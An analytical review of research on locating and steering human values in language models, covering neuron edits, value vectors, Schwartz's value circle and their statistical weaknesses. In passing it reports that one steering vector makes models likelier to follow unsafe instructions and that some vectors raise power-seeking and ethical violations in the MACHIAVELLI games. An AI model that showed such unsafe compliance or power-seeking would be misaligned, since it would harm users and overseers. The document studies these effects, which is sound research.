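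The second point is weaker than it seems, though, because the test prompt tells the model to imagine that it is a real person and to write about its authentic feelings. This encourages the model to invent a character, and the edit may only determine which one. A model that invents a more adventurous person after an edit would not necessarily give more adventurous advice to a user who asks about a pension. One could repeat the test with the ordinary system prompt and ordinary requests for advice.

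NeVA is less open to this objection. Yang and colleagues train their probes on stories about people who act for or against a value, without instructing the model to adopt it, and their test questions ask for advice about other people's decisions. A probe can classify these stories using value understanding alone, but when an edit based on the probe changes what the model recommends, the probe's direction also has some influence on value orientation.

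Han and colleagues classify ValueLocate as a study of prompted values. They found that some neurons contribute both to the values a model expresses when instructed to and to those it expresses without instruction, while others contribute to only one. ValueLocate's neurons could be of any of these types. Researchers could find out by comparing them with the neurons behind unprompted answers in the same model.

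The LLM judge, G-EVAL, adds to the uncertainty because it measures how strongly a value is present in the text. An exaggerated answer may therefore score higher than sensible advice that gives the value due weight. In the personality study by Deng and colleagues, five people ranked the answers and placed those from the study's method slightly above those from detailed prompts. Su and colleagues report no such human check of edited answers.

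Even a successful edit does not show where the model normally produces the behaviour. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that in one model, switching off neurons gave the strongest signal in layers 13 to 15, but the edit that prevented repetition worked in layers 10 and 12. Rankings of neurons were also unstable. In two models, repeated measurements on the same prompt shared on average only about 10% and 20% of their top 100 neurons. Repetition is a much simpler behaviour than favouring a value, so researchers should check a list of value neurons in the same way before relying on it.

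### Neurons that serve several purposes

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so editing them to change a value can damage other abilities. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, measured this damage for the personality method that ValueLocate resembles. They applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The unedited model solved 75.4% of them. Editing to strengthen a personality trait lowered this score by 16 points on average, and editing to weaken one lowered it by 41. Deng and colleagues had described most of the declines in their own tests as slight.

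Part of the loss in performance may come from the personality the model takes on rather than from shared neurons. When Deng and colleagues made a model more neurotic, it became anxious and unsure of its explanations, and its answers got worse. But personality does not easily explain the largest loss in Zheng and colleagues' tests, 66 points, which came from reducing openness to experience. There is no obvious reason why a person with low openness would be unable to do arithmetic.

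Zheng and colleagues then selected neurons more strictly, keeping only those whose activity differed greatly between high-trait and low-trait texts, both in absolute terms and relative to the neuron's usual variation. This reduced the number of edited neurons from about 21,000 to about 700 per trait and direction, while the average personality score fell only from 9.43 to 9.11 out of 10. The losses on GSM8K shrank to about 10 points for strengthening a trait and 5 for weakening one. Most of the neurons in the larger set were evidently not needed to change the personality.

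In their data, an average of 29% of neurons in layer 12 differed between high-trait and low-trait texts by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. By that standard alone, all of these would count as "personality neurons". If the same is true of values, there may be no small, separate group of value neurons to find, and the length of any list will depend mostly on the cut-off.

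MMLU may not reveal damage to multi-step reasoning. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the original personality method ruined many multi-step calculations but reduced scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by only 5 to 6 points. NeVA's stable MMLU scores therefore do not show whether its edits harm longer reasoning. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the edited models' factual accuracy or logical reasoning.

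## Directions for values, with and without instructions

Researchers can shift a model towards a value by adding a value vector to the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer. This approach, which Jin and colleagues use in their method ConVA, doesn't require selecting neurons. Han and colleagues used value vectors to study whether a model expresses a value in the same way when a prompt tells it to as when nothing does. If the two have little in common, researchers can learn little from role-play experiments about what a model favours without instructions.

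### The smallest push that satisfies a classifier

For each value and layer, Jin and colleagues train a linear classifier on 100 pairs of texts with matching contexts. It computes a score from the activation x and converts the score into a probability:

score = w · x + b

probability that the text expresses the value = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The value vector is w divided by its length, so it has length 1 and points in the direction where the score rises fastest.

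Most steering methods add the same multiple of the vector to every token. ConVA instead calculates, for each token, the smallest amount that raises the probability to a chosen target. Adding one unit of the value vector raises the score by the length of w, which gives

push = (score needed for the target − current score) / length of w

For a target probability of 0.9, the score has to reach ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. If the current score is −1 and w has a length of 2, the push is (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. Tokens with higher scores need less:

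| Current score | Current probability | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 |

The push is the smallest only as measured by the classifier, and its size depends on how steep the classifier is. If w and b were both twice as large, the classifier would divide the texts at the same boundary, but the score of −1 would become −2, and the push would shrink to (2.2 + 2) / 4 = 1.05. With 200 texts and thousands of numbers per activation, many classifiers can separate the groups, and their steepness depends partly on the training settings. Jin and colleagues also set a separate target for each value, ranging from 0.88 for conformity to 0.975 for security in Llama-2-7b-chat.

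ConVA shifts every token's activation, one layer after another, in the layers where the classifier gets more than 90% of test texts right. It skips the last five layers because changes there made the text less fluent.

A separate, smaller language model, trained to detect values in arguments, rates how strongly the user's query relates to the target value, and ConVA intervenes only if the rating passes a threshold. The thresholds range from 0.6 for achievement to 0.007 for hedonism, so the detector evidently gives very low ratings even to questions about pleasure.

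### Control, fluency and general ability

One test question is whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more modern ones. The unedited Llama-2-7b-chat calls this a personal decision and starts a list of pros and cons. When ConVA steers the model towards tradition, it answers that people should honour and cherish such celebrations.

Each value had 100 questions of this kind. GPT-4o judged the answers for control success and for fluency, meaning correct grammar. Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 29.6% in control success on Llama-2-7b-chat, with fluency of at least 97% for every value. The alternatives included a prompt stating that the model has a high level of the value, and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds a difference in means at a fixed strength.

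Three people then rated the answers to 100 of the questions:

| Method | Control success, by rater | Fluency, by rater |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30%, 40%, 43% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| CAA | 49%, 52%, 47% | 86%, 86%, 85% |
| ConVA | 79%, 87%, 83% | 100%, 99%, 100% |

The human raters agreed closely, so ConVA's lead does not depend on using an LLM judge. But they judged responses by the same question as GPT-4o, and blunt responses pass more easily, as in the NeVA tests.

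On four subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the unedited model scored 0.476. ConVA's "smallest sufficient" push lowered the score to 0.455 with the gate and to 0.272 without it. The score without the gate is close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

The gate prevents this by leaving the intervention off. Jin and colleagues chose subjects they considered unrelated to the ten values, such as astronomy, so these questions are easy for the gate to screen out. A user's question about savings or surgery involves security and could well open the gate, so the ungated score better indicates the risk for such questions.

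Yang and colleagues, who developed NeVA, got a very different result when they ran ConVA without the gate. Average MMLU scores stayed within two percentage points of the unedited score on all three models. They also found ConVA's control uneven, with little or no gain for some values, including conformity and power. Jin and colleagues had also found lower success for power. Both of Yang and colleagues' findings would make sense if their version steered the models less strongly, since weaker steering does less damage and changes fewer answers. This is only a guess, because the two groups also used different models.

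Like ConVA, persona vectors gave weak control over values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) adapted this steering method, which was designed for character traits, to Schwartz's values. Some values shifted, but the overall effect was limited even at the best strength tried.

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value, then steered its activations towards that value. Steering worked about as well as it did without the instruction, so it can override what a prompt says about values.

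### Security next to self-direction

Jin and colleagues also measured the cosine between every pair of value vectors. In layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, vectors for values in the same higher-order group tended to point in similar directions. But so did the vectors for security and self-direction, which belong to opposing groups. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models do not replicate the human value system and in some respects conflict with it.

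A simpler explanation is that the similarity comes from the training texts. GPT-4o wrote the positive texts for every value under instructions to highlight the value's importance, with a satisfying conclusion suggested. All ten vectors may therefore share a component for stories in which someone acts with purpose and succeeds, which would make any two of them look more alike. Subtracting the average vector from each one before comparing them, as Abootorabi and colleagues did in their test with 20 values, would remove this component.

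### Two sets of answers to the same requests

Han and colleagues class ConVA as a method for intrinsic values because it does not tell the model to hold a value. However, GPT-4o wrote the training texts, and the model being studied only reads them. Han and colleagues computed their vectors from the studied model's own answers to get closer to what it expresses.

The model answers each user request twice for every value, once with an empty system prompt and once with a system prompt that prioritises the value. To avoid depending on one wording, the second prompt is drawn at random for each request from 500 prompts, which combine five templates with 100 definitions of the value. A typical prompt states "You value Stimulation" and adds a definition. GPT-4o-mini then sorts the answers. The difference in means within the answers given with the empty prompt is the intrinsic vector, and the difference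 within the answers given with the value prompt is the prompted vector.

They chose the difference in means after comparing it with classifier weights like those in ConVA. Their classifiers separated the activations well, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but the weights steered the model less effectively than the difference in means. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intrinsic difference in means raised PVQ scores by 2.41 points and the classifier's vector raised them by 1.72. The comparison used a single steering strength, and a longer vector has more effect at the same strength, so part of the gap may come from vector length. Yang and colleagues likewise found that CAA controlled values more consistently than ConVA, although its text lost fluency for several values.

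### Separating what the two vectors share

For the same value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors have a positive cosine, so they overlap. To find out what each can do without the other, Han and colleagues remove from one vector its projection onto the other:

intrinsic remainder = v_int − [(v_int · v_prompt) / (v_prompt · v_prompt)] × v_prompt

Suppose the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted vector is (1, 3). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives 6, and doing the same with the prompted vector and itself gives 10. The overlap is therefore 6/10 of the prompted vector, or (0.6, 1.8). Subtracting it from the intrinsic vector leaves (2.4, −0.8), which is at a right angle to the prompted vector. Swapping the roles gives a prompted remainder of (−0.8, 2.4).

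Each remainder in this example keeps 80% of its vector's length. This percentage is always the same for both remainders, because it depends only on the angle between the vectors. If one remainder steers much better than the other, a difference in the share of length lost cannot explain it, but a difference in the vectors' original lengths could.

For other analyses, Han and colleagues describe both vectors with two new axes, which they obtain from a singular value decomposition. When the vectors are equally long, the first axis lies halfway between them and the second is at a right angle to it. In the example, the axes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1):

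(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

(1, 3) = 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1)

The first is the shared axis. The second is a contrast whose two ends are called the intrinsic-unique and prompted-unique axes, so moving an activation towards one moves it away from the other.

The researchers sorted neurons into three kinds (shared, prompted-unique and intrinsic-unique) by the axis that their output directions followed most closely. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shared neurons outnumbered each of the other two kinds at every threshold they tried. Multiplying the activations of shared neurons by seven raised PVQ scores by an average of 1.44 points across five languages, compared with 0.86 for prompted-unique neurons and 0.39 for intrinsic-unique neurons. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a milder edit to any of the three kinds lowered the average score.

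It is harder to tell what these neurons respond to. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most. Depending on the threshold, only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons had a recognisable connection to values. One of the top shared neurons for both conformity and power responds to phrases about recurring intervals, such as "daily" and "monthly".

### Questionnaire scores in five languages

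The researchers tested the vectors mainly with the PVQ. They computed the vectors from English answers, added them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and gave the model the questionnaire in five languages. The table shows how much the target value's score rose on the six-point scale, averaged over the ten values.

| Language | Intrinsic vector | Prompted vector | Intrinsic remainder | Prompted remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
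| English | +1.86 | +2.44 | +0.23 | +1.31 |
| Chinese | +1.37 | +1.49 | +0.56 | +0.99 |
| Spanish | +2.13 | +2.71 | +0.87 | +1.96 |
| French | +2.05 | +2.46 | +1.28 | +1.89 |
| Korean | +1.29 | +1.95 | −0.58 | +1.96 |
| Average | +1.74 | +2.21 | +0.47 | +1.62 |

Both vectors work in other languages, so they do more than promote English words. Without the overlap between them, the intrinsic vector loses about three quarters of its effect, while the prompted vector loses only about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds something the intrinsic vector lacks. They also found that the part unique to the prompted vector can make models more likely to follow some instructions unrelated to values, including unsafe ones, but it does not reliably make them follow precise formatting rules.

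These are the most favourable figures. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave high PVQ scores, subject to a limit on the loss in MMLU, so the questionnaire was partly a tuning set. Other models responded less reliably. At the same strength, the prompted vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by 1.71 points in Chinese, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mostly got worse outside English. In four further models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, average scores rose by 0.66 to 1.12 points with intrinsic vectors and by 0.87 to 1.81 points with prompted ones.

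The format of the questionnaire matters even more. In a second version, the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10. The intrinsic vector raised scores by 0.98 points and the prompted vector by 1.04, about a tenth of the scale, whereas on the rating form they had moved scores by 35% and 44% of the scale. The intrinsic remainder raised scores by 0.48 points and the prompted remainder by 0.52, although the prompted remainder had a much larger effect than the intrinsic one on the rating form.

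### Dilemmas and adventure games

Choices between conflicting values are a harder test. For the dilemmas written by GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer and picked whichever expressed the target value more strongly. It usually picked the steered answer for both vectors, and slightly more often for the prompted vector. The results were similar on Value Portrait, the rating test built from chatbot conversations.

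MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games, provides a better check because nobody asks the model about values. It chooses actions to advance a story, and the benchmark counts how often those actions seek power or violate ethical norms. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards power and benevolence and measured the change relative to the unsteered model:

| Vector | Power-seeking | Ethical violations |
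|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, power | +6.6% | +9.0% |
| Prompted, power | +11.3% | +12.3% |
| Intrinsic, benevolence | −3.2% | −9.8% |
| Prompted, benevolence | −3.1% | −7.5% |

All eight changes are in the direction Schwartz's theory would predict. The effects are modest and were measured for only two values in one model, but the vectors clearly influence more than how the model describes itself. The intrinsic vector for benevolence did at least as well as the prompted one, so the ranking of the two kinds of vector on the questionnaire does not hold everywhere.

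The benevolence vectors also resemble existing persona vectors for altruism and forgiveness. The intrinsic benevolence vector has cosine similarities of 0.31 and 0.37 with them, while the intrinsic power vector has cosine similarities of 0.03 and −0.21.

### Why prompted answers repeat themselves

Steering with intrinsic vectors produces somewhat more varied text than steering with prompted ones. In answers to the dilemmas, 65.4% of three-word sequences were distinct with intrinsic vectors and 61.9% with prompted ones. The gap was much larger for the remainders, with 71.3% for intrinsic and 34.3% for prompted. When the target was achievement, intrinsic steering often produced the words "work" and "project", whereas prompted steering produced "achievement" and "goals".

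The same contrast appears in the tokens the vectors promote. Prompted vectors mostly promote a few words closely tied to the value. About a fifth of the top tokens for the prompted remainders were not English, and many of these were translations of value words, such as the Chinese word for "freedom" under self-direction. This may help explain why prompted remainders work so well on translated questionnaires.

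Han and colleagues tested whether this is a property of prompting or whether the model just picked up the words in the prompt. They wrote prompts that describe behaviour, such as a tendency to seek out difficult tasks, without naming the value, and then measured diversity again. The second column adjusts for length, and the third measures how unpredictable the word sequences are.

| Source of the vector | Distinct three-word sequences | Adjusted for length | Entropy |
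|---|---|---|---|
| No value prompt | 0.637 | 0.682 | 9.82 |
| Prompt describing behaviour | 0.626 | 0.655 | 9.57 |
| Prompt naming the value | 0.531 | 0.556 | 9.31 |

They describe the improvement as slight and conclude that narrow vocabulary is a fundamental property of steering based on instructions. But avoiding the value's name closed about 90% of the gap on the first measure, almost 80% on the second and about half on the third, which suggests that most of the lost variety in the steered text came from the wording of the prompts. The conclusion holds up better for the vectors themselves, which still promoted almost as narrow a set of tokens as before.

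### The circle in the shared axes

The researchers checked whether the ten shared axes, one for each value, form Schwartz's circle. They used principal component analysis, which finds the plane that captures the most variance, or spread, among a set of points. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two components capture 72.5% of the variance. Ten directions at right angles to one another would give only 22%, so the shared axes lie close to a plane. On that plane, values from the same higher-order group are near one another. The contrast axes show no such pattern.

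Points on a plane need not form a circle in the right order. To measure the fit, Han and colleagues used Procrustes analysis, which rotates and rescales one map to match another as closely as possible. An R² of 1 means a perfect match. They compared the shared axes with random directions and, for the ten values, also with the real axes under shuffled labels:

| Model | Four groups | Four groups, random directions | Ten values | Ten values, random directions | Ten values, shuffled labels |
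|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |

The R² for the four groups is 0.6 to 0.7, but random directions reach more than 0.5 because four points are easy to rotate and stretch into something like a square. The 95% intervals for the shared axes and the random directions overlap in all three models.

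Shuffling the labels of the ten values makes the fit clearly worse, so the order of the values is not arbitrary. But the fit is clearly better than that of random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The shared axes therefore reflect some of the relations in Schwartz's theory, most convincingly in that model, but do not reproduce the full circle.

Some of the order may also come from answers that GPT-4o-mini counted as expressing two neighbouring values, since shared texts make vectors more alike.

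### What "intrinsic" can mean

The intrinsic vector for power is the average difference between unprompted answers that express power and unprompted answers that do not. Researchers can compute it for any model that sometimes expresses power, whether in half of its answers or in one of a hundred. Its existence shows that the model can express power without instructions about values, but not that it favours power over anything else. The word "intrinsic" can therefore mislead, because it suggests values that belong to the model.

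The answers that express a value also tend to come from requests on different topics than the other answers, so the intrinsic vector probably contains a good deal of information about topic. Intrinsic-unique neurons for achievement fit this reading, because they respond to mentions of personal projects, effort and setbacks even when the text names no value. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode intrinsic values through broad contextual associations, but a leftover difference in topic would produce the same pattern.

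A better design would hold the request constant. The model could answer the question about leaving a steady job 50 times, and the judge would separate the answers that lean towards security from those that lean towards adventure. Repeating this for many requests and averaging the differences between the two groups would cancel out the effect of the topic. The resulting vector would track which value the model leaned towards, which is closer to value orientation.

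GPT-4o-mini both sorts the answers and judges the steered dilemmas, so if it misidentifies a value, the error can affect the vector and then raise the vector's score. The MACHIAVELLI scores avoid this circularity because they come from the benchmark's own labels.

Han and colleagues compare the answers of existing chatbots with and without a prompt to express particular values. They do not train a model towards a chosen value, although their summary for general readers presents the result as a comparison between training a model to express values and prompting it to do so. The unprompted answers reflect everything in the chatbots' training, including a general habit of being helpful. It is still an open question whether training a model to favour tradition, for example, would strengthen its intrinsic vector for tradition.

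### Changed orientation or changed wording

If steering raises a model's PVQ score for security, the model may now favour security, or it may just be more likely to endorse sentences about safety. Steering affects every token, including those of the portrait in the prompt, so it may change how the model processes the question as well as what it prefers. Free-form answers shift much less, which suggests that part of the effect is specific to the rating form.

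Part of the effect could also come from a general tendency to agree. Han and colleagues report the rise in the target value's own score without centring it, so a vector that made the model agree with every portrait would also score well. Agreement alone cannot explain the MACHIAVELLI results, because there the power and benevolence vectors moved behaviour in opposite directions.

Steering can also strengthen the expression of a value while leaving the advice much the same. In one dilemma, Emily leads a software team with a deadline approaching and must decide whether to ask her colleague Jake, who has problems at home, to work extra hours. The unsteered model's suggestions are a private conversation, flexible hours, a lighter workload and perhaps a later deadline. With the intrinsic benevolence vector, the answer is that Emily should not ask him, followed by largely the same measures plus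 counselling. A judge looking for the stronger expression of benevolence would reasonably choose the second answer, although Jake would be treated almost equally well under either.

Han and colleagues use this example to explain why steering has little effect on values that already score highly. Across models, higher starting scores went with smaller rises, with correlations of −0.66 for intrinsic and −0.74 for prompted vectors. A ceiling on the scale would produce this pattern, but a vector that pushed every answer towards the same high rating would too. That would be a cruder effect than strengthening an existing preference.

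Even if a vector really changes the target value, it may not represent that value as people understand it. Abootorabi and colleagues found that some steering methods whose directions bore almost no relation to Schwartz's circle still changed target values about as well as other methods did. To separate preference from wording, researchers could give steered models ordinary requests with two reasonable courses of action and have people record only which one the model recommends. If steering towards security makes the model recommend a steady job more often, and not just mention safety more often, its preference has changed, at least for that kind of decision.

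## Whether the internal directions form Schwartz's circle

A vector for security can steer a model well without showing how security relates to other values inside the model. If those relations follow Schwartz's circle, vectors for neighbouring values should point in similar directions, and vectors for opposite values should point away from each other.

### A predicted similarity for every pair

Abootorabi and colleagues tested this prediction with 20 values, which form 190 pairs. They spaced the values evenly around the circle, 18 degrees apart, and counted the steps between two values by the shorter way round. For each pair, the predicted similarity between the two vectors is

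predicted similarity = cos(18° × number of steps)

The table applies the formula to independent thought, one of the two narrower values within self-direction.

| Steps from independent thought | Value | Angle | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent action | 18° | 0.95 |
| 3 | Hedonism | 54° | 0.59 |
| 5 | Power through dominance | 90° | 0 |
| 7 | Face | 126° | −0.59 |
| 10 | Tradition | 180° | −1 |

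The exact numbers depend on spacing the values evenly around the circle. Adding or removing one value also changes which pairs count as opposites. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) leaves out objectivity and spaces the other 19 values evenly, so no value has an exact opposite. The paper describes even spacing as one reasonable choice among several.

Abootorabi and colleagues' main measure, a rank correlation, depends less on the exact numbers. It shows whether pairs of values that are closer on the circle tend to have more similar vectors. A score of 1 means the two orderings match perfectly, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

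### Vectors from seven steering methods

The researchers took 200 questions for each value, each with a positive and a negative answer, and kept a tenth for testing. They worked in the layer where the activations for the two kinds of answer were easiest to separate. Some steering methods rotate an activation or move it along a curve instead of adding a fixed vector. To compare all the methods, the researchers defined a value vector as the average change a method makes to the activations. They subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair.

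Four of the methods find a direction by comparing activations for positive and negative answers. CAA uses the difference between their means. SAS computes a similar difference using the features of a sparse autoencoder, and SphericalSteer rotates activations towards CAA's direction without changing their length. ODESteer trains a classifier and moves each activation in small steps towards the classifier's positive side.

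The other three methods start from the model's output. OPT adjusts a vector until positive answers become more likely and negative ones less likely. BiPO trains a vector so that adding it makes positive answers more likely and subtracting it makes negative ones more likely. COLD-Steer estimates how activations would change if the model took one training step towards the positive answers.

The gains in the table are percentage-point increases in how often the model chose the answer expressing the target value over the alternative.

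| Method | Starts from | Correlation with circle, Qwen3.5-9B base | Same, instruction-tuned | Same, Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Activations | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | Activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Activations | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | Activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
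| BiPO | Output | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Output | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Output | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

The methods that start from activations recover part of the circle, while the others recover almost none of it. The highest correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranking of pairs. The agreement between CAA and SphericalSteer is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be, because SphericalSteer uses the direction from CAA.

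Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that the methods trained on output steer about as well as the others but rely on shortcuts that ignore how values relate to each other. The claim about steering is roughly true of Qwen. On Llama, the methods trained on output raised the target value by only 6 to 8 points, while SAS, CAA and SphericalSteer raised it by 18 to 20.

The results for the output-trained methods may also suggest that the circle does not reflect what makes a model choose one value over another. If it did, vectors trained to change that choice should form the circle too. A difference in means also captures the subject matter of the answers, so the circle may come from subject matter instead.

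The score of 0.22 for raw activations may be too low. With these activations, closely related values were only 0.0009 more similar than values from opposing groups, compared with 0.395 with SAS. A gap that small is typical of activations that have not been centred by subtracting their average, since they all point in nearly the same direction. If the researchers did not centre the raw activations, part of the steering methods' advantage comes from centring.

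### Model size and instruction tuning

The researchers also computed CAA vectors for base models from several families. The correlation with the circle rose with model size in every family they tested at more than one size.

| Family | Correlation with the circle, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.25 (0.8 billion), 0.34 (2), 0.41 (4), 0.46 (9) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7), 0.31 (14), 0.33 (32) |
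| Gemma-3 | 0.13 (1), 0.30 (4), 0.41 (12) |
| One size only | Falcon 0.20 (7), Mistral 0.32 (7), Llama-3.1 0.37 (8), Gemma-4 0.38 (31) |

SphericalSteer showed the same rise in both Qwen families, while the correlations for raw activations stayed between 0.14 and 0.22 with no steady trend. General ability does not explain all the differences. Gemma-4 with 31 billion parameters, one of the strongest open models in the comparison, scored lower than Qwen3.5 with 4 billion.

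The comparisons between model families are less reliable than the trend with size. Abootorabi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.37 for CAA on Llama-3.1-8B when they compare families, but 0.50 for the same method and model when they compare steering methods. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between similarly sized models from different families. With the higher figure, Llama would score higher than Qwen3.5-9B, and newer families would no longer appear to have an advantage at that size.

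Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for all seven methods and for raw activations. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that further training conflicts with the model's inner representation of values. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of only one model, so the result may not generalize. If it does, it is evidence against reading the circle as a map of a chatbot's own preferences, because the base model's vectors fit the circle better even though it has only learned to predict text and has not been trained to behave as an assistant with consistent priorities.

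### Effects on neighbouring and opposite values

The circle also predicts how steering towards one value affects the others. Steering towards caring for close others should strengthen dependability, which is next to it, and weaken the pursuit of dominance, which is opposite. Yang and colleagues measured the unwanted effects as value leakage. To test whether the whole pattern follows the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of 20 values and scored the model on test questions for the other 19, which gave 380 measurements per method.

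Some vectors raise scores for every value, and some values are easy to raise. To remove both effects, the researchers subtracted the average result for the vector and the average result for the value being tested. Suppose steering towards caring raises dependability answers by 12 points and dominance answers by 4. If the vector raises all values by 8 points on average, and these two values are about as easy to raise as the rest, the adjusted effects are +4 for dependability and −4 for dominance.

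They grouped the adjusted effects by distance on the circle, averaged each group and checked whether the averages fell as the distance increased from one step to ten. A score of 1 means the averages fell at every step. On Qwen, the methods that start from activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and the output-trained methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the methods that start from activations scored between 0.43 and 0.99. The output-trained methods scored below zero, so their vectors tended to help distant values more than near ones.

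Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But a negative adjusted figure only means that a value rose less than expected. In the example, dominance has an adjusted effect of −4 even though the model chose dominance answers more often than before. All three of their transfer measures use adjusted figures, so they show that near values gain more than distant ones, but not that opposite values fall.

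They also argue that a method's fit to the circle predicts its side effects better than its success with the target value does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, fit had a correlation of 0.84 with their main transfer measure, and success with the target value had a correlation of 0.78. That difference is too small to separate the two predictors with so few observations. The difference was larger, at 0.18, on a measure that uses Schwartz's groups instead of steps around the circle, but it comes from the same 14 combinations.

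*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) approaches the question by measuring how strongly values change together when researchers steer a model, not by comparing vectors. It reports that the most affected values lie in adjacent parts of the circle. This agrees with the theory, but one cluster of neighbouring values is much weaker evidence than a complete circular order would be.

None of these correlations shows that the angles between vectors cause the side effects. A more direct test is to change the angles and see whether the side effects change too. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* did this for personality traits by putting all the vectors at right angles to one another. This removed the overlap between vectors but barely affected the models' behaviour. If the same is true of values, the vectors and the side effects may both follow the circle because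 they reflect the same texts.

### What chance and centring can produce

The published p-value for the best correlation is below 10⁻¹³, which would practically rule out chance if the 190 pairs were independent. The value matches the usual formula for independent observations, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors, and each vector appears in 19 of them. If the texts for hedonism are poor, for example, all 19 similarities involving hedonism can change together. The pairs therefore contain less information than 190 separate measurements.

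A permutation test accounts for this dependence. The researcher shuffles the names of the 20 values thousands of times, leaving the vectors unchanged, and recalculates the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit the circle at least as well as the real names do. Abootorabi and colleagues' appendix describes only standard tests over 190 observations, but Han and colleagues shuffled value names when they tested their ten shared axes. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 5,000 shuffles to test whether directions for emotions match human ratings of pleasure and arousal. No shuffle reached the real correlation, so the p-value was about 0.0002, the lowest possible with 5,000 shuffles.

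The strongest correlations would probably pass such a test, although their p-values might be much larger. With a fresh sample of texts, the correlations for CAA and SAS were 0.44 and 0.45 on Qwen and 0.53 and 0.45 on Llama. The result for raw activations and several results for the instruction-tuned model are less secure, because their correlations are only around 0.2.

Centring raises a different problem because, as with questionnaire scores, subtracting the mean creates some opposition by itself. Centring two vectors, such as (3, 1) and (1, 1), produces exact opposites, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With 20 centred vectors of equal length, the average similarity between pairs is always −1/19, or about −0.05.

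However, centring does not determine which pairs are similar. The predicted similarities also average −1/19, and a rank correlation does not depend on the average level. Without centring, a shared component could hide the differences between vectors, as may have happened when Jin and colleagues found security close to self-direction. Centring is reasonable here as long as researchers interpret the order of the similarities and not their signs.

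### Texts that carry several values

Many of the arguments used to build these vectors are labelled with several values, and vectors built from the same texts are more alike. If people tend to express neighbouring values together, this overlap could create part of the circle.

The internal directions do seem to form Schwartz's circle. *Value Faces* (2026) rated the values that people showed in their conversations. The average correlation was 0.26 between ratings for neighbouring values and −0.17 between ratings for opposite values. A conversation that scored high on stimulation, for example, also tended to score high on hedonism and low on conformity. *Value Portrait* (2025) found something similar with test items. When an item correlated strongly with two values in the same direction, those values tended to be close on the circle. Even items from the 21-item version of Schwartz's own questionnaire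 correlated with an average of 2.62 values each, so texts that express a single value may be rare.

The table compares the correlations with the circle for the original texts, the paraphrased texts and the sample in which about half of the arguments have a single label.

| Vectors | Model | Original texts | Paraphrased texts | More single-label texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Qwen3.5-9B base | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
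| CAA | Qwen3.5-9B base | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Raw activations | Qwen3.5-9B base | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| SAS | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| CAA | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Raw activations | Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Paraphrasing changed little. Reducing the number of texts with several labels had a larger effect, especially on Qwen, where the SAS correlation fell by about 40%.

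Abootorabi and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the different mix of texts, because the correlation for raw activations fell too. But they computed the raw activations by averaging over the same positive answers, so overlapping texts would inflate that correlation as well. We would therefore expect both correlations to drop if multiple labels had produced part of the circle. Clear correlations remain, so the overlap probably does not explain the whole circle. It is unknown how much correlation would remain if every text had only one label.

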